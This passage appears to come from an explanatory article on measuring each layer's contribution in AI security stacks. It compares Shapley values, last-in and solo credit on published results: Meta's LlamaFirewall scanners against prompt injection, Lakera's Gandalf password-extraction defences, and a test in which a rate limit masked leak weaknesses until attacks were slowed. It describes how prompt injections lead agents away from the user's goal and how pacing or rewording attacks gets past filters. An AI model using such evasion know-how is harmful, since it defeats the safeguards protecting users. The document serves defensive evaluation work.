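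Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed a remedy in 1995. They remove the risk factors one at a time and record how much each removal adds, which they call the sequential attributable fraction. In one of their examples, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%, so dust added 10 percentage points. Averaging what a factor adds over every order of removal gives its average attributable fraction, which is the same as the Shapley value. For the brain tumours, this gives 41.4% for birthweight and 37.7% for processed meat, which add up to 79.1%.

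The average has critics in epidemiology too. Mason and Tu quote Rowe and colleagues' objection that it isn't realistic to eliminate one risk factor completely while the others stay as they were. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) address part of this problem by modelling how ten risk factors for stroke affect each other, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. They averaged over 10,000 random orders, since ten factors have more than 3.6 million. The ten averages added up to 88.6%. Physical inactivity received 19.5%, compared with 16.5% when the model ignored its effects on the other factors. A layer that rewrites messages for later layers has a similar indirect effect, which should be included in its credit.

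Mason and Tu prefer to remove the factors in the order in which they act, so smoking in pregnancy comes before low birthweight. A company could likewise use the order in which its layers run, but the first layer would then get credit for everything it catches that later layers would also have caught.

Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, argues that the right fraction depends on its purpose. Health officials want to predict what a planned measure will achieve, which is much like deciding whether to buy a layer. A court may want to divide responsibility for a disease among those who caused it, which is much like dividing credit among layers.

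### Importance measures in engineering

Reliability engineers use several importance measures to rank the parts of a system, and each can be calculated for A and B. The figures here assume that A and B miss attacks independently, so 2% of attacks get past both.

| Measure | What it compares | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk achievement worth** | Risk if the part has failed, divided by the current risk | 10 | 5 |
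| **Birnbaum importance** | Change in the risk for each point of change in the part's failure rate | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Fussell–Vesely importance** | Share of the current risk that involves a failure of the part | 100% | 100% |

Risk achievement worth is the last-in contribution written as a ratio. It is 10 for A, because ten times as many attacks succeed without it, and it would be 1 for a redundant B, because removing B would not change how many succeed.

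Birnbaum importance shows where to spend money on improvements, which none of the four credit measures does. Cutting A's miss rate from 10% to 9% stops 0.2 more attacks in 100, whereas cutting B's from 20% to 19% stops only 0.1 more. It is therefore better to improve A here, even though it is already the better layer, provided that a one-point cut costs the same for both.

The Fussell–Vesely figures total 200% because an attack succeeds only if both layers miss it, so each layer is involved in every successful attack. Engineers accept this because they use the measure to rank parts and don't expect the shares to sum to 100%.

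### Objections to Shapley credit

Kumar and colleagues criticise the use of Shapley values to explain a model's prediction by dividing it among inputs such as a person's age and income. Most of their objections also apply to dividing credit among layers, some more strongly than others.

The most serious concerns copies. Suppose the company adds C, an exact copy of B, to the original pair. The stack still stops 98 attacks. The 72 that A and B both stopped now divide three ways, and the 8 that only B stopped divide between B and C:

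| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the copy** | 54 | 44 | – | 98 |
| **After the copy** | 42 | 28 | 28 | 98 |

B and its copy now have a combined credit of 56, up from 44 for B alone, and A's credit has fallen by 12. A vendor could therefore raise its share of the credit by splitting one filter into two identical ones. Genuinely improving a layer can also shift credit to it from the others. Yang's extra cloud patterns added nothing to the stacks, but they would have raised the rules' Shapley value and lowered the judges'.

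One fix that Kumar and colleagues discuss is to average over only some of the orders. If every order puts an original before its copy, the copy gets no credit. They object that the results then depend heavily on what the analyst already knows or assumes. For layers, this dependence is acceptable where some orders are impossible. The model's trained refusals, for example, are always active, so it makes sense to put them first in every order and credit the other layers only with stopping attacks that get past them. For two filters from rival vendors, nobody can say which is the original, so it is sensible to treat the pair as one layer.

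Another objection is that the average includes stacks nobody would use. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why anyone should care how a measure behaves for combinations that perform badly. Of B's 44 points, 40 come from the order in which B works without A, which doesn't matter to a company that will never switch A off. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that an average of many comparisons doesn't answer any specific question. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood a popular Shapley tool but still used its results to decide whether a model was ready for release.

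Defenders of the Shapley value reply that leaving out one item at a time is misleading too. If two inputs carry the same information, each seems worthless because the other is still there, whereas the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree but doubt that this solves the problem. They recommend a slightly modified leave-one-out measure, mainly because it is simple and has a clear meaning. If two identical filters each have a Shapley value of 45, the company can at least tell that the pair is doing something. But neither measure shows that the company can remove either filter as long as it keeps the other.

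Kumar and colleagues also question Shapley's fourth condition, on adding the values from two groups. Game theorists they quote call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because adding two games may have no clear meaning. This objection is weak for layers, because it is natural to add attacks typed by users to attacks hidden in documents.

Their examples of models that multiply their inputs are more relevant. In these models, every input can get the same score whatever its size. The alarm and the response team also get equal credit, although the alarm works 80% of the time and the team 90%. Equal credit is fair, since neither stops an attack without the other, but it doesn't show which to improve. Birnbaum importance measures how much improving each one would help. Raising the alarm's success rate by one percentage point stops 0.9 more attacks in 100, and raising the team's by one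 point stops 0.8 more.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input that matters to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero. Under the veto rule with fixed verdicts, a layer's Shapley value is zero only if the layer never adds anything, because it averages additions that are all zero or more. But if a layer may release cases that another layer flagged, its value can be zero even when it affects the result. For example, if a layer stops 20 attacks alone but releases 20 of the attacks that A would have blocked, it adds 20 when counted before A and −20 when counted after A. Its Shapley value is zero, although the company would stop 20 more attacks without it.

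*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defense that Shapley values simply measure a different kind of importance, because people have justified their use with strong claims, such as that an input with no influence gets a score of zero. A report that uses Shapley values for layers can avoid this problem by calling them a division of credit and listing each layer's last-in contribution next to them.

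### Credit for Meta's two scanners

Meta's LlamaFirewall, a security system for AI agents, is useful for comparing the measures because its developers published all four results needed to compare two layers. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested two scanners against prompt injections. Prompt Guard 2, the classifier also used in the BARBICAN experiments, looks for typical attack wording in what the agent reads. AlignmentCheck, a large language model, checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal.

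| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| **Prompt Guard 2** | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| **AlignmentCheck** | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| **Both** | 1.75% | 42.68% |

The next table gives each scanner's credit, in percentage points of attack success.

| Measure | Prompt Guard 2 | AlignmentCheck | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solo** | 10.10 | 14.74 | 24.84 |
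| **Last-in** | 1.14 | 5.78 | 6.92 |
| **Shapley** | 5.62 | 10.26 | 15.88 |

The scanners together prevent 15.88 points, and only the Shapley values add up to that total. Prompt Guard 2 is about two thirds as valuable as AlignmentCheck by the solo figures, but only about a fifth as valuable by the last-in figures.

The choice between AlignmentCheck and Prompt Guard 2 also depends on how much each one reduces the agents' ability to complete ordinary tasks. Without AlignmentCheck, attack success would rise from 1.75% to 7.53%, but the agents would complete 47.0% of ordinary tasks instead of 42.7%. Without Prompt Guard 2, attack success would rise only to 2.89%, and task completion would rise by only 0.4 points. Prompt Guard 2's last-in contribution is therefore 1.14 points, but removing it would increase the number of successful attacks by about 65%.

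The product rule does fairly well here. Starting from the undefended rate of 17.63%, it predicts that 1.23% of attacks get past both scanners, and the actual figure is 1.75%. This corresponds to a φ of about 0.16. Some independence is expected because the scanners read different text.

The test was easy in some respects. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the scanners on recorded conversations, so attackers could not adapt, and all the attacks used one style. They also counted an attack as prevented if either scanner flagged the conversation at any point, which would include a flag raised after the damage was done.

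### Attacks that only one defence catches

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Its developers at Lakera, an AI security company, used it to compare three defences: a search for forbidden words, a language model that checks the conversation, and long instructions that tell the chatbot how to protect the password. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) sent the last message from each player's session to all three defences.

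Of these attacks, 14.5% were blocked by all three defences and 87% by at least one, so more than 70% were blocked by only one or two. Each defence also caught some attacks that the other two missed, so each has a last-in contribution above zero.

The overlap might be greater on ordinary attacks. Many of the messages had just beaten the defence they were written for, so choosing them this way guarantees some disagreement between the defences. Pfister and colleagues also left out attacks that a short warning in the chatbot's instructions could stop, and all three defences might have caught those.

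The verdicts are also enough to compare rules for combining the defences without running anything again. Three defences can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and a rule either blocks or allows each one, so there are 256 possible rules. The veto rule stopped 87% of attacks but let through only 62% of a small set of harmless requests written to look suspicious. Blocking only when all three defences agreed let through 99% of the harmless requests but stopped only 15% of attacks. With equal weight on both goals, the veto rule scored 0.75, the unanimous rule scored 0.57, and the best rule scored 0.79. A defence's credit would differ under each of these rules.

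Players who attacked the combined defences directly found them much harder. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who had beaten all three defences separately later beat a level that used all three, though some of the others may never have tried. The gap between request overlap and the residual may explain much of the drop.

### A rate limit that hid another weakness

A test that leaves out some combinations of layers can give credit to the wrong one. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran 17 kinds of test attack against four versions of a simple program that imitates a chatbot. One version had no defences, and another had a filter that refused messages containing typical attack phrases. A third had only budget controls, which capped answer length, allowed only one AI model, and limited each user to five requests a second. The full stack had both the filter and the budget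 controls, plus a login for the list of tools and a scrubber that removes passwords and similar secrets.

The table shows how many weaknesses the tests found.

| Type of weakness | No defences | Filter only | Budget only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breaking the chatbot's rules** | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Revealing sensitive information** | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unprotected tools** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
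| **Revealing the chatbot's instructions** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unlimited use** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Of 40 findings, the filter removed 15 and the budget controls removed 34. These add up to 49 because the budget controls also removed all 15 findings that the filter removed, so the filter looks redundant.

Yet the budget controls cannot recognise an attempt to extract secrets. The tests for that weakness send several requests in a row, and the rate limit cut them off before the chatbot leaked anything. Other tests failed because they came from the same address shortly after a burst of requests. The weaknesses were still there, and an attacker who waited a second between requests could have used them. Maiorano warns that a company that later lifts the limit for its heaviest users would bring back a risk that seems unrelated to the limit.

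Maiorano then sent a larger set of 60 attacks slowly enough to stay under the limit. The budget controls blocked none of them and the filter blocked six, so the slower pace reversed the ranking of the two defences. When a language model reworded the attacks, the filter blocked only 5 of 300. These results cover only messages to the chatbot, so they don't measure the budget controls' effect on excessive use.

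The design also leaves some credit unassigned. The six findings about tools disappeared only in the full stack, which added two controls at once. The login is almost certainly responsible, but we can't confirm that from the numbers alone. Four groups of controls can be combined in 16 ways, and Maiorano tested four of them. He notes that measuring interactions would require testing every combination, and that for larger stacks testers could use a fractional design, which tests a carefully chosen subset and assumes that interactions between many layers are small.

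### Recording every layer's verdict

Testers can often avoid running each combination of layers separately. If every layer checks every case, even after another layer has blocked it, and the system records all the verdicts, one run is enough to calculate what any subset of the layers would have stopped. Chennabasappa et al. and Pfister et al. both obtained their combined results this way.

Suppose a company does this for three layers and 100 attacks:

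| Layers that flagged the attack | Attacks |
|---|---|
| **A, B and C** | 40 |
| **A and B** | 20 |
| **B and C** | 5 |
| **A only** | 15 |
| **C only** | 10 |
| **None** | 10 |

To find out what a stack of A and C would stop under the veto rule, the company counts the attacks that A or C flagged, which is 90. The same table gives the four credit measures:

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
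| **Solo** | 75 | 65 | 55 | 195 |
| **Cumulative, in the order A, B, C** | 75 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| **Last-in** | 15 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| **Shapley** | 38.3 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 90 |

B and C have the same Shapley value, and B performs better than C when each is used alone. But removing B would let through no additional attacks, whereas removing C would let through ten more.

The company should do the same with harmless cases, so that it can also calculate the false alarms of every subset of layers. It is better to record each layer's score than just its verdict, so that an analyst can try other thresholds without rerunning the layers. In live traffic, a random sample of cases is enough, as in Babu and colleagues' system.

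The method works only if the layers are fixed, and that condition fails in several common situations:

- **A layer changes what others read.** A paraphraser or a warning label alters the text, so verdicts recorded with it in place are wrong for a stack without it.
- **A layer remembers earlier cases.** Maiorano's rate limit blocked a request because of the requests before it, so the verdict depended on how the tester ordered and timed them.
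- **A block changes what happens next.** An attacker rewrites a blocked message and an AI agent tries another route, but a recorded conversation continues as if nothing had happened.
- **A person is one of the layers.** Reviewers who read every case see more harmful ones than they would behind a filter, and probably miss a smaller share of them.
- **A stage receives only forwarded cases.** Fixed-verdict tests are a better guide to its influence.

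An output classifier can't be tested on an answer that the model never wrote, so the tester has to let the model answer requests that the input filter blocked. That is safe for a chatbot in a closed test, but an agent that takes actions has to run in an isolated environment.

A company can check whether the condition holds by assembling a few of the subsets and attacking them. With five layers, testing the full stack and each stack that leaves out one layer takes six runs. If the recorded verdicts predict all six results well, the company has some reason to trust the calculations for the other combinations. If they predict poorly when a particular layer is missing, that layer is probably interacting with the others, and the company has to work out its credit by testing assembled stacks.
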